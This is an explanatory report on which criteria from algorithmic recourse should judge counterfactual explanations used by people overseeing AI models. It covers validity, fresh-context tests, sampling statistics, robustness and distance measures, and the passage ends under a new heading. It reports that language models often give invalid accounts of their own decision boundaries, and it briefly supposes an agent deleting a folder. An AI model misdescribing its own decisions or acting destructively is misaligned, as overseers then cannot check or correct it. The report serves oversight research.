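# Which criteria from algorithmic recourse should govern counterfactuals used to oversee AI models

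## Counterfactual explanations, recourse and oversight

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a model's decision by describing a changed input that would have led to a different decision. In the usual example, a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the bank tells the applicant that it would have been approved with a higher income. Much of the research on such explanations concerns algorithmic recourse, which means advising people on what to change to reverse a model's decision about them. Since the late 2010s, this research has developed criteria for telling good counterfactuals from bad ones.

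Suppose an applicant and an auditor both ask why a model rejected a loan application. The applicant wants approval, while the auditor wants to know what the model relies on and would want to know it just as much if the model had approved the loan. The auditor is an overseer, meaning anyone who checks a model's decisions in order to approve, correct or stop it, including developers, regulators and users who supervise an AI system as it works. Overseers also use counterfactuals, and some now ask language models to write them about the models' own decisions. But the criteria they inherit were developed for applicants, and what makes a counterfactual good depends on how the person asking intends to use it. Each criterion therefore needs to be reassessed for oversight.

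A toy model small enough to check by hand will serve throughout. It scores loan applications on three features, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

Score = 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt + 0.5 (if the postcode is A) − 2

The bank approves at a score of 0 or above. The inputs that score exactly 0 form the decision boundary, where the model's decision switches. Our applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and a home in postcode B. The score is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0 − 2 = −0.9, so the bank rejects the application. Raising only the income, to 62.5, gives 2.5 − 0.5 + 0 − 2 = 0, an approval. "With an income of $62,500 you would have been approved" is therefore a counterfactual explanation, and it is true. It gives the applicant a target. The auditor learns that income matters and how much more of it would have been enough in this case, but learns nothing about debt or postcode. Real overseers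 seldom have a readable formula like this one. We include it so that the reader can compare any explanation with what the model actually does.

### The search for a nearby input

Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, trace counterfactual explanations of predictions to 2014, when Martens and Provost set out to explain why a classifier had labelled a website as adult content. Their explanation was a list of words whose absence from the site would have changed the label. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, then gave the idea the form that most later work builds on. They were addressing the dispute over whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions. They proposed counterfactuals because a company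 can give them without disclosing, or even understanding, how its model works. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change for a better result. Recourse grew out of the aim of finding out what to change, while the auditor cares mostly about understanding the decision.

In their definition, a counterfactual explanation states that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that if those variables had had other values, with all the rest constant, it would have returned a different score. Many such statements are true of any one decision. To pick one, Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input x′ that solves

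min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's output on the changed input, and y′ is the target output. The squared difference is a loss that is zero when the model's output equals the target and grows as the output gets further from it. The distance d(x, x′) measures how far the changed input is from the original. The weight λ sets how much the loss counts relative to the distance.

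The toy model shows why λ has to be large. If y′ = 0 and only income can change, the sum is smallest at an income of 62.5 − 312.5/(λm), where m is the constant by which the distance scales income. When λm is below about 14, raising income adds more to the distance than it takes off the penalty for missing the target, so the search leaves the applicant at 40. As λ grows, the answer approaches 62.5 from below but never reaches it. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. A search that stops too early returns an input that the model still rejects.

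For the distance they suggest a weighted sum of absolute differences:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between a person's value and the median in the data. Dividing by it makes a change of a given size count for less in a feature that varies a lot between people and more in one that hardly varies. Adding up absolute differences rather than squared ones tends to produce counterfactuals that leave most features unchanged.

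The choice of the distance d can matter as much as the model. In one experiment, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and law school entrance exam score. They then asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With a plain sum of squared differences as the distance, and race limited to the two values in the data, the counterfactual for a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3 had a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so this impossible jump counted as a small change. With the weighted distance, the counterfactual for the same student and network kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

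Two of the five students the paper lists are black, and under the weighted distance their counterfactuals changed their race to white as well as raising their exam scores. The counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged. Someone who read only the white students' explanations would find no sign that the network used race, even though it did. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. They also doubt that explanations of single decisions are the best way to find systematic bias, and expect more from statistics over many cases. I would not dispute that where an auditor has thousands of decisions to compare.

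 An overseer who has to approve or stop a single decision, however, has only that decision to go on.

### Recourse and its criteria

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, say a person has recourse when they can get the result they want without the model changing. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, similarly describes the task as finding which changes an individual can make to overturn an unfavourable decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, use a stricter definition, in which a rejected loan applicant has recourse when they learn both what profile would have got the loan and what actions would have led to that profile. The profile is a counterfactual explanation, and finding it requires only the model's inputs and outputs. Recommending actions also requires knowing how the features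 influence one another in the world. Karimi and colleagues found that the great majority of methods provided only the profile.

Ustun and colleagues look for the action a that takes the least effort, such that f(x + a) is an approval and a belongs to A(x), the set of actions open to that particular person. If the person cannot alter a feature, A(x) permits no change in it. The search minimizes effort instead of distance, and it excludes whole regions of the input space, however informative they might be about the model.

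In principle an overseer could ignore all this and use plain counterfactual explanations. In practice the two have grown together. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, reviewed 39 papers and remarked that newer methods for counterfactual explanations take account of what people can feasibly change, so that the difference from recourse has blurred. An auditor who picks up a standard tool may well get the applicant's preferences with it. The usual criteria are these:

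- Validity: the model does change its decision when given the changed input.
- Proximity: the changed input is close to the original under a stated distance, and the closest valid one is called the minimal counterfactual.
- Sparsity: few features change.
- Plausibility: the changed input is realistic, meaning likely under the distribution of real data.
- Actionability: the person concerned could make the change.
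- Diversity: the counterfactuals in a set differ from one another.
- Causal consistency: when one feature changes, the features it influences change with it as they would in the world.

Verma and colleagues show how several of these enter the Wachter objective. They restrict x′ to inputs that the person could reach, and add penalties for the number or size of the changes and for distance from the training data. Only the loss term concerns the model's decision. The rest of the formula ranks the counterfactuals that reverse that decision, and the ranking determines which ones people see.

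### Where counterfactuals come from

The method of Wachter and colleagues is a search algorithm that tries changed inputs on the model and keeps the best one it finds. Karimi and colleagues sort such algorithms by the access they need. Some only query the model, submitting an input and reading off the decision, so an outside auditor could run them through the same interface that customers use. Others, including the Wachter method, need gradients, which show how the output responds to a slight change in each feature. A third group, which includes the method of Ustun and colleagues, needs the model's full specification. With that access, Ustun and colleagues' method can prove, for a linear model, that no permitted action would reverse the decision.

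If a search tests its final candidate on the model, an overseer can know whether that candidate reverses the decision. The search may still find no candidate, or return one that fails. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 recourse methods, using at most 50 people with unfavourable predictions from each dataset. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the Wachter method found valid counterfactuals for everyone when the model was linear and for 74% when it was a small neural network. A method named LARR fell from 100% to zero, though on a credit dataset it still succeeded for 78% of people with the neural network. LARR fits a simple stand-in to the model around the original input and searches the stand-in, so its results depend on how closely the two match. An overseer should therefore ask whether a search queried the model itself or an approximation of it.

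Counterfactuals are harder to find for text than for tabular data, because text has no short list of features to adjust. One can swap keywords, such as replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review, and see whether the model's output changes. A more flexible approach is to have a second language model edit the text. The second model doesn't need access to the first model's internals, but someone must be able to run the edited text through the first model. Otherwise, the edit reflects only the second model's prediction of how the first would respond.

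*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CHIVE that works this way. An investigator model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, looks through a target model's responses for unexpected behaviour, then runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and samples new responses. In one case the target, Gemma-3-27B, was explaining a short program and misstated the range of its random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to the neutral "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the result is a change in a rate rather than the yes or no that the loan model would give.

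The measured rates are valid regardless of the investigator's ability. A weak investigator may choose uninformative edits, but it cannot change how the target responds to them. The investigator's written explanations of why the behaviour occurred are less reliable. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of them to be partly incorrect or to miss important causes, and treat only the experimental outcomes as ground truth.

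A language model can also write a counterfactual explanation for its own decision, called a self-generated counterfactual. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that judges a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 to be at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have to be different, and the model replies that it would have predicted low risk at a pressure of 110. This kind of counterfactual is the easiest to obtain, because the clinician only has to ask. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because the reply is the model's prediction about its own behaviour, and nobody has yet tested it by running the model on a man with a pressure of 110.

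An overseer can check a counterfactual with a fresh-context test, giving the model the changed input in a new conversation that doesn't show the original decision. A model that can see its earlier answer, and its own claim about what would change it, may simply answer consistently with them. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) include this check in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, where the model classifies a text, edits it to reverse the classification, then classifies the edited version. They conclude that self-generated counterfactuals are useful evidence of behaviour but don't give direct access to a model's internal reasoning. Mayne and colleagues found that such counterfactuals were often wrong or uninformative.

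### Faithfulness

The auditor's main requirement is faithfulness, which is not among the seven criteria. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. For counterfactuals, it can be defined as how accurately an explanation reflects what determines the model's decision, whether or not that counts as reasoning.

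Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from how convincing it looks to people, which they call plausibility. Recourse researchers use that word for realistic inputs, so this report uses "persuasiveness" instead. An explanation can be persuasive without being faithful at all. Suppose developers train a separate text generator on explanations that people have written, and attach it to a classifier. It will produce similar explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to what the classifier does. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's reasoning. They argue that whether the explanation is faithful then has legal consequences, so one that is persuasive but unfaithful may be the worst case.

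An explanation can also help people work better without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights the words on which a model supposedly relied. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their results improve, even though the highlights don't show what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation is simpler than the model it describes and so must lose something. Researchers would then ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use and kind of input.

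The term "faithfulness" needs care because Kalyvas and colleagues use it for the share of counterfactuals that reverse the model's decision, which this report calls validity. Ahmed and colleagues score recourse methods on validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility and running time. They also test for diversity and for whether the advice still works after the model is retrained, but they do not score faithfulness.

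The omission makes sense for recourse. If our applicant raises her income to $62,500 and gets the loan, the advice was good, whatever other factors the model uses. Ustun and colleagues state that the actions they compute do not reflect the principal reasons for a prediction and are not designed to reveal how the model operates. They point out that American law requires a lender who denies credit to state the principal reason, and they propose also giving the applicant a list of changes that would bring approval, since a reason may give her nothing to act on. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) go further in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that counterfactuals in general show what to change to reach a goal but do little to explain why the present outcome occurred.

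That claim seems too strong. The sentence about $62,500 does tell the auditor something about why the bank said no, which is that the income was too low given the debt and postcode. It leaves out the rest of the formula, so a faithful picture of the model would need more counterfactuals, chosen with the auditor's question in mind. Each counterfactual would also have to be true, and this is the part of faithfulness that an overseer can check by running the model.

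## Validity: whether the change alters the decision

Anyone who can run the bank's model can check the sentence "With an income of $62,500 you would have been approved" by entering 62.5 in place of 40 and seeing whether the model approves. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, state the rule that distance-based search methods share, which is to return a changed input only if it changes the model's decision and no other such input is nearer. A method that follows this rule has already run the model on whatever it returns, so its counterfactuals are valid by construction unless it takes a shortcut, such as querying a stand-in for the model.

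A language model that writes a counterfactual for its own decision only predicts that the decision would switch, without running the changed input to check. Suppose a language model decides on loans and follows the toy formula. When asked what would have changed its rejection of an applicant, it answers that an income of $60,000 would have been enough. The score at 60 is 2.4 − 0.5 + 0 − 2 = −0.1, which is still a rejection. The applicant will discover the error when she reapplies, but an auditor who files the explanation away won't, so the auditor has more reason to test it.

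Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, could test the changed application on themselves before proposing it. That comes closer to a search. But they would do this in a conversation that already contains the original decision, which can change the result.

### The fresh-context test

Step by step, the fresh-context test goes as follows:

1. Give the model the original input, with the instructions it normally works under, and record its decision.
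2. Ask for a changed input on which it would decide differently, and for the decision it would then make.
3. Copy out the changed input alone, without any remark the model attached to it, such as "this applicant now qualifies".
4. Open a new conversation with the same model version, instructions and settings, enter the changed input, and record the decision.
5. Compare that decision with the original one and with the one the model predicted.

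The model must not see the original decision in step 4, because otherwise "approve" is the answer that fits the conversation, whatever the merits of the changed application.

In step 2, by contrast, the original decision can remain in the model's context. Kalyvas and colleagues compared three ways of asking for a counterfactual. Continuing the conversation in which the model had made its decision gave the highest share of reversals in 12 of 20 settings.

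Step 5 calls for two comparisons because they can give different results. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solving a school problem about a box of sweets. The box weighs 2 pounds, triples in weight, gains 2 pounds and then doubles, and the model correctly answered 16. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model raised the starting weight to 3 pounds. In a new conversation, it answered 26 to the revised problem, for which the correct answer is 22. The edit is valid if validity only requires a different output, but it was wrong as an explanation because the model had offered it as a problem to which it would answer 25.

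### How often language models pass

Kalyvas and colleagues adapted their procedure from an early version of the test in *Are Self-Explanations from Large Language Models Faithful?* by Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024). Madsen and colleagues asked Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models for three kinds of explanation: the most important words in a text, a version with the important words masked, and a counterfactual. They concluded that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the data.

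*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared asking models for counterfactuals with asking them to quote the phrase that had most influenced their decision. It tested three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on 200 food recall titles and 200 film review snippets. The quoted phrases often agreed with what human annotators had marked but did not fully match the models' decision process. Counterfactuals could be faithful and close to the original text, though each needed its own check. In one, Llama 3 had judged a review negative and replaced "Alas, these are only hints" with "And indeed, these are more than just hints". An overseer can run the model on the edited review to see whether the decision changes, whereas a claim that "Alas" was the most important word gives no particular input to test.

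The fullest figures come from Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, who tested seven open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. They drew 250 examples from each class, or 250 problems for mathematics. For each one, they randomly picked a different decision as the target and asked the model to revise the input to reach it. They then gave the model the revised input twice, once in a new conversation and once with the original decision and the revision request still in context. The table gives the percentage of counterfactuals that reached the target for the four larger models, with the new-conversation result first.

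| Task | Llama 70B | Mistral 24B | Gemma 27B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no decisions about people | 90 / 77 | 84 / 90 | 84 / 67 | 84 / 66 |
| Income above $50,000, from census data | 67 / 99 | 53 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 34 / 50 |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 88 / 71 | 82 / 100 | 75 / 92 | 77 / 96 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94 / 86 | 98 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 92 / 54 |
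| School mathematics | 13 / 61 | 0 / 86 | 6 / 85 | 3 / 54 |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 87 / 69 | 84 / 98 | 23 / 29 | 72 / 95 |

The mathematics row shows that keeping the original conversation in view can distort the test. The answer to a problem doesn't depend on the earlier conversation, yet Mistral's pass rate rose from 0% to 86% when the target number was visible. An auditor who tested in the same conversation would have accepted most of Mistral's counterfactuals. The auditor can't correct for this by marking the results down, because keeping the conversation in view sometimes lowers the pass rate, as it did for the DeepSeek model on film reviews, from 92% to 54%.

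Arithmetic errors partly explain the low scores in mathematics. The researchers told the models to give only the answer, and a model could miss the target by revising the problem badly or by solving the revised version incorrectly. In the sweets example, the model did both. The census task is a better guide for someone auditing a loan model, because it has the model read a description of a person and place them above or below a threshold. In that task, the rates in a new conversation ranged from 34% to 100%.

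The wording of the request also mattered. When Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had the models first name the parts of the input behind their decision and then edit only those, Llama 70B's pass rate fell from 90% to 47% on decisions about people, while Mistral 24B's rose from zero to over 70% in mathematics. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so these percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for current models. But an overseer should expect a pass rate measured on one task with one prompt to be a poor guide to other tasks and prompts.

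### Models that sample their answers

Most of those figures come from runs at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word. Deployed models often run with some randomness, so a single changed decision could be due to chance.

Say a language model screens loan applications and rejects one that mentions a two-year career break. The model writes that it would have approved the application without the break. An overseer runs the original 30 times and gets 27 rejections, then deletes the break and gets 12 rejections in 30 runs. The rejection rate has fallen from 90% to 40%. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance if the overseer repeated the experiment, is

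√(0.9 × 0.1 / 30 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 30) ≈ 0.105

The fall is 50 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 29 to 71 points (1.96 standard errors either side), so the break clearly affects the model's decision.

If the measured rates are the true ones, an overseer who ran each version once would have seen a rejection followed by an approval with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, so the test would have missed a large effect almost half the time. Even if deleting the break made no difference and the model rejected both versions 90% of the time, 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of tests would show a rejection followed by an approval, falsely suggesting an effect.

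An overseer who already has a decision to explain may leave out the 30 runs on the original, but those runs help show whether that decision was unusual. If the model approves this application nine times in ten and the overseer is reviewing a rejection, rerunning the application unchanged will usually produce an approval, so almost any edit will seem to reverse the decision.

Thirty runs are enough to detect large effects, such as the effect of the renamed parameters on Gemma's programming error, but too few to detect small ones. If rejections had fallen from 27 to 24, the interval would have run from a rise of 8 points to a fall of 28. The overseer would need about 100 runs of each version to tell a true ten-point fall from no change.

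Rates also show that applicants and auditors want different things from validity. Suppose deleting the break had reduced the rejections from 27 to 18. The model would still reject the application most of the time, so the counterfactual would fail as advice to the applicant, but it would still be good evidence for an auditor. The interval for the fall in the rejection rate runs from 9 to 51 percentage points, and an auditor should know about an effect anywhere in that range. An overseer should therefore record the size of the change and not discard an edit just because the usual decision stays the same.

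*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier work to three tasks and to models of up to 70 billion parameters, and again found that self-generated counterfactuals do not necessarily change the model's prediction. It proposes sampling several candidates at a high temperature and checking each one. On average, this took a sixteenth of the time needed by SHAP, a standard method that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction.

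They also give a formula for the number of tries needed. In the simplest case, where each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Reaching a 95% chance of a valid counterfactual would take eight tries at the DeepSeek model's 34% success rate on the census task, and 99 at its 3% in mathematics. These numbers are optimistic because some texts are harder than others, so real tries on one text are unlikely to be independent.

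The method gives the overseer a true statement about the model's behaviour, but only because testing confirms it. Nineteen failures and one success are poor evidence that the model can identify what drives its decisions. If the model's decisions are random, a useless candidate can also pass the test by chance. Suppose a model approves one application in ten regardless of its content. If the overseer tests 20 useless candidates once each, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The overseer therefore has to test the winning candidate again, on new samples, before believing it.

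### What a validity claim can assert

Up to this point a valid counterfactual has been one changed input that gets a different decision. People often read more into it. "It rejected her because of her income" could mean that one particular higher income would have brought approval, or that any other income would have, or that everyone on the higher income gets approved. Amgoud and Cooper separate these readings. They treat desirable properties of explanation methods as axioms, nine in all, and prove which combinations of them no method can satisfy. Three of the axioms concern validity:

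- Weak validity: putting the new values into this input, and leaving the rest alone, changes the decision.
- Sceptical validity: replacing the named values of this input with any others, and leaving the rest alone, changes the decision.
- Strong validity: no input that contains the new values gets the original decision, whatever the rest of it looks like.

Their example is a model that suggests where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

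| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Suppose the day is freezing, your friend likes reading, and the model picks the cinema. The counterfactual "If your friend had liked skiing, the model would have picked the mountain" is true and weakly valid. It is not strongly valid, because on a mild day the model picks the cinema even for a friend who likes skiing. "If the day had been hot, the model would not have picked the cinema" is strongly valid, because the model picks the beach on every hot day.

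Suppose an overseer reads that the model picked the cinema because the friend likes reading, and concludes that it would have picked somewhere else for a friend with any other taste. That is the sceptical claim, and it is false because the model also picks the cinema for a climber. The claim is also false for temperature, since the model still picks the cinema for a reader on a mild day. Even changing both features doesn't guarantee a different decision, because the model picks the cinema for a skier on a mild day. But when the model picks the mountain for a climber on a mild day, the sceptical claim holds for either feature, because any other temperature, or any other activity, would have changed the decision.

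The loan model has the same ambiguity. An income of $62,500 is weakly valid for the applicant with a debt of $10,000, but the bank rejects someone with that income, a debt of $20,000 and a home in postcode B, who scores 2.5 − 1 + 0 − 2 = −0.5. An auditor who turned the explanation into a general rule about incomes would misdescribe the model. A strong claim about income requires a figure high enough for approval whatever the applicant's debt and postcode, which is $175,000 if debts never exceed $100,000.

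Testing the stronger claims also takes many more runs of the model. If an input has ten features with five possible values each, testing a weak claim takes one run, on the changed input. Testing a sceptical claim about one feature takes four runs. Testing a strong claim about one new value takes 5⁹ runs, nearly two million, because the other nine features can take any values. Text has no finite list of alternatives, so an overseer can only sample them. If 100 randomly chosen inputs containing the new value all get a different decision, exceptions could still make up about 3% of such inputs.

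Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods aim only at weak validity, which is also all the fresh-context test checks. This is partly a choice and partly unavoidable. They prove that no method can always return an explanation, build it only from values the input actually has, and guarantee that any replacement of those values changes the decision, for every model and input. In the example of the friend who likes reading on a freezing day, the candidate explanations are the temperature, the activity and the two together, and each has a replacement that leaves the decision at the cinema. A method must either return nothing in such a case or give up the guarantee.

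A language model asked which feature made the difference is likely to name one even when no single feature did. An overseer who wants the model to report such cases should therefore tell it that "no single feature" is an acceptable answer, and should not count that answer as a failure.

A similar result shows that there may be no new feature values that guarantee a different decision regardless of the other features. For example, a model with two yes-or-no features might accept an input only when they match. If both are yes, changing the first to no leads to a rejection, but only if the second stays yes, because the model also accepts two noes.

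A looser kind of explanation establishes only that some replacement of the named values would change the decision, without specifying which replacement. Amgoud and Cooper call it useless to a human user. That is true for an applicant, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses postcode at all may need nothing more, since a single replacement of the postcode that changes the decision shows that it does.

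### Validity that lasts

Recourse takes time to carry out. If the applicant spends two years raising her income to $62,500 and the bank retrains its model in the meantime, advice that was valid when she received it may no longer work. Researchers call a counterfactual robust if it stays valid through such changes. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kinjo, 2025) lists four forms of robustness from earlier work. The first three require a counterfactual to stay valid when the model changes, across several equally accurate models, or when the person carries out the change imprecisely. The fourth requires that similar people with the same prediction receive similar counterfactuals.

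Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) address the first of these in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* by looking for a change that would still bring approval under the worst shift in the model's parameters within a set range. In the toy model, suppose retraining could lower the weight on income by a tenth, from 0.04 to 0.036. The applicant would then need 2.5 / 0.036 = 69.4, so the robust advice is to aim for $69,400. She may earn $6,900 more than she needed to, but she is protected if the model does shift.

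An audit concerns the model that made the decision, so the margin distorts the auditor's results. For an applicant with the same debt in postcode A, the boundary is at an income of 50, but the robust figure is 2 / 0.036 = 55.6. The current model requires applicants in postcode B to earn $12,500 more than those in postcode A. An auditor who mistook the two robust figures for thresholds would put the difference at about $13,900. The error is small here because the model is simple and the assumed shift is mild. It grows with the margin, and the auditor may not know that the tool added one.

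Robustness across several models is worse for an audit. Kinjo trains different kinds of model on the same data, such as a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network, and searches for changes that improve the predictions of several at once. This makes sense for someone who is about to spend money on the result and doesn't want to rely on one model. But suppose the bank's model uses postcode and other equally accurate models do not. A counterfactual that changes only the postcode works on the bank's model and fails on the others, so a search that required agreement would discard the evidence the auditor was looking for.

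Kinjo also cites theoretical work by Pawelczyk and colleagues, who found that small, sparse changes are easier for people to make, while counterfactuals that stay close to real data are more likely to remain valid under a different model. An overseer of a single model has no reason to accept a larger change for that stability.

Counterfactuals right at the boundary can also help detect changes in a model, because they are the first to fail when it changes. An overseer can keep a file of them and rerun them after every update. Those that no longer alter the decision show where the new version decides differently. The file has to include the model version, instructions and settings, since a change in any of them could move the boundary.

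An overseer does need some robustness. The result should hold when the model samples its answers again and, for text, when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. If "career break" changes the decision and "two years out of work" does not, the model may be responding to the phrase rather than to the time out of work.

### What validity leaves open

An overseer needs validity because an invalid counterfactual is a false statement about the model. But validity alone is easy to achieve. An applicant with an income of 200, no debt and a home in postcode A scores 8 − 0 + 0.5 − 2 = 6.5, so "if you had been this person, you would have been approved" is a valid counterfactual for anyone the bank turned down, and the explanation is the same for all of them. A language model can likewise reverse its verdict on a film review by writing a new review. Gemma 27B reached 99% validity on film reviews,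 but its edits averaged 72% of the length of the text.

Validity doesn't show which part of a change altered the decision. Suppose a counterfactual raises the applicant's income to $62,500 and also changes her birthday, and the bank's model approves her. The validity test doesn't show that the birthday was irrelevant. To find that out, the overseer would have to undo the changes one at a time and rerun the model after each.

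Sometimes nobody can test whether a counterfactual is valid. A person who receives an automated decision by letter usually has no access to the model, and the company may have retired the version that made the decision. A counterfactual can also be too vague to turn into an input, like "if the applicant had seemed more reliable". Dehghanighobadi and colleagues limited their study to classification and problems with whole-number answers because it is hard to judge automatically whether an open-ended answer has changed as the model predicted. If a model writes a report, any edit to its input will change the report in some way, so someone has to define which differences count.

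Explanations from AI agents that act over many steps are even harder to test. Suppose an agent deletes a folder and says it would have kept the folder if one file had had a label. To test this, the overseer needs a copy of the files as they were before the deletion and a record of everything the agent had read and done up to that point. Parts of that history may depend on the label being missing, so it is not obvious what history to include when rerunning the agent with the label added.

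In cases like these, the overseer has the model's prediction but no direct way to check it. The pass rate on similar decisions that the overseer can rerun gives some idea of how far to trust the prediction. Those decisions would have to be very similar, because the rates Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found varied considerably between tasks and prompts.

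## Proximity and sparsity: how small the change should be

A counterfactual that gives the applicant an income of $200,000, no debt and a home in postcode A is valid but unhelpful. Proximity and sparsity are meant to rule out such answers. Applicants want small changes because they have to carry them out. Auditors don't, but small changes help them locate the decision boundary more precisely. If an auditor knows only that the bank rejects the applicant at an income of $40,000 and would approve her at $200,000, the threshold could lie anywhere in between. A rejection at $62,000 and an approval at $62,500 narrow it down to a $500 range.

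A small change is also less likely to include parts that don't affect the decision, such as a new birthday on top of the higher income. Freiesleben (2020) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that only the closest valid input shows a change that was necessary. That input can't include a change that has no effect, because undoing it would give a closer valid input.

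### How the distance picks the answer

What counts as near depends on the distance. Our applicant can reach a score of exactly 0 by raising her income from 40 to 62.5. She can also get there by raising it to 50 and clearing her debt of 10, since 2 − 0 + 0 − 2 = 0. Three common measures compare these options differently:

- Weighted L1 distance, Σₖ wₖ|xₖ − x′ₖ|, multiplies the absolute change in each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If every weight is 1, it gives the total change in dollars. Wachter and colleagues set each weight to 1/MADₖ.
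- Gower's distance divides each change by the range of that feature in the data, then averages over all p features: (1/p) Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ. A category such as postcode contributes 0 if it stays the same and 1 if it changes.
- The count of changed features, also known as L0 distance, is the usual measure of sparsity.

Suppose incomes in the bank's data have a range of 200 and debts a range of 50.

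| Measure | Raise income by 22.5 | Raise income by 10, clear debt of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total dollars (thousands) | 22.5 | 20 |
| Gower's distance | (22.5/200) / 3 = 0.0375 | (10/200 + 10/50) / 3 ≈ 0.083 |
| Features changed | 1 | 2 |

In total dollars, the nearer option includes the debt. By the other two measures, it is income alone. The model is the same throughout.

A search under an L1-type distance favours whichever feature moves the score most per unit of distance. A thousand dollars off the debt adds 0.05 to the score and a thousand dollars of income adds 0.04, so a search that measures distance in dollars clears the debt first. Under Gower's distance, crossing a feature's whole range counts as the same distance for every feature. That would move the score by 8 points for income, 2.5 for debt and 0.5 for postcode, so the search changes only income. A feature can therefore appear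 in a counterfactual because the model gives it a lot of weight or because the distance measure treats changes to it as small. An auditor who doesn't know which distance a tool uses can't tell which explanation applies.

The choice of distance can hide the effect of a feature such as postcode. Changing postcode adds 1/3 to Gower's distance, while getting the same 0.5 points from income adds (12.5/200)/3, or about 0.021. The minimal counterfactual will therefore never include a change of postcode for anyone who could get approval through a higher income within the range. An auditor who suspects that feature would have to choose a distance that gives less weight to changing it.

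The distance used to find counterfactuals for an applicant should measure the effort each change takes. Many people would find it easier to pay off $10,000 once than to earn an extra $12,500 every year, and the right weights vary from person to person. An auditor doesn't need to measure effort and is better off dividing each change by the feature's range or typical spread, which compares the change with the differences between the people the model has to distinguish. The auditor can also run the search under several distances and keep all the results, since every valid counterfactual accurately describes the model's behavior.

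Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, note that counting changed features is a crude measure, because a $200 raise and a $10,000 raise each count as one change. They trace the preference for sparse explanations to psychological research on how much information people can hold in mind at once, usually put at five to nine items. But few researchers have tested counterfactuals on users, and some studies of explanations found that people preferred more complex ones. A stronger reason for an auditor to value sparsity is that if changing only one feature switches the decision, that feature made the difference, given the values of the others.

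A sparse change can still overshoot the boundary, since raising income to 200 also changes just one feature. The NICE method can overshoot because it takes its new values from a real case. It finds the nearest case that the model correctly puts in the other class, then copies that case's values into the original one feature at a time until the decision switches. At each step, one version copies the feature that moves the score most, and another copies the feature that moves it most per unit of distance. If the nearest approved applicant earns 80, the method can propose an income of 80 but not 62.5.

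### Language models asked for small changes

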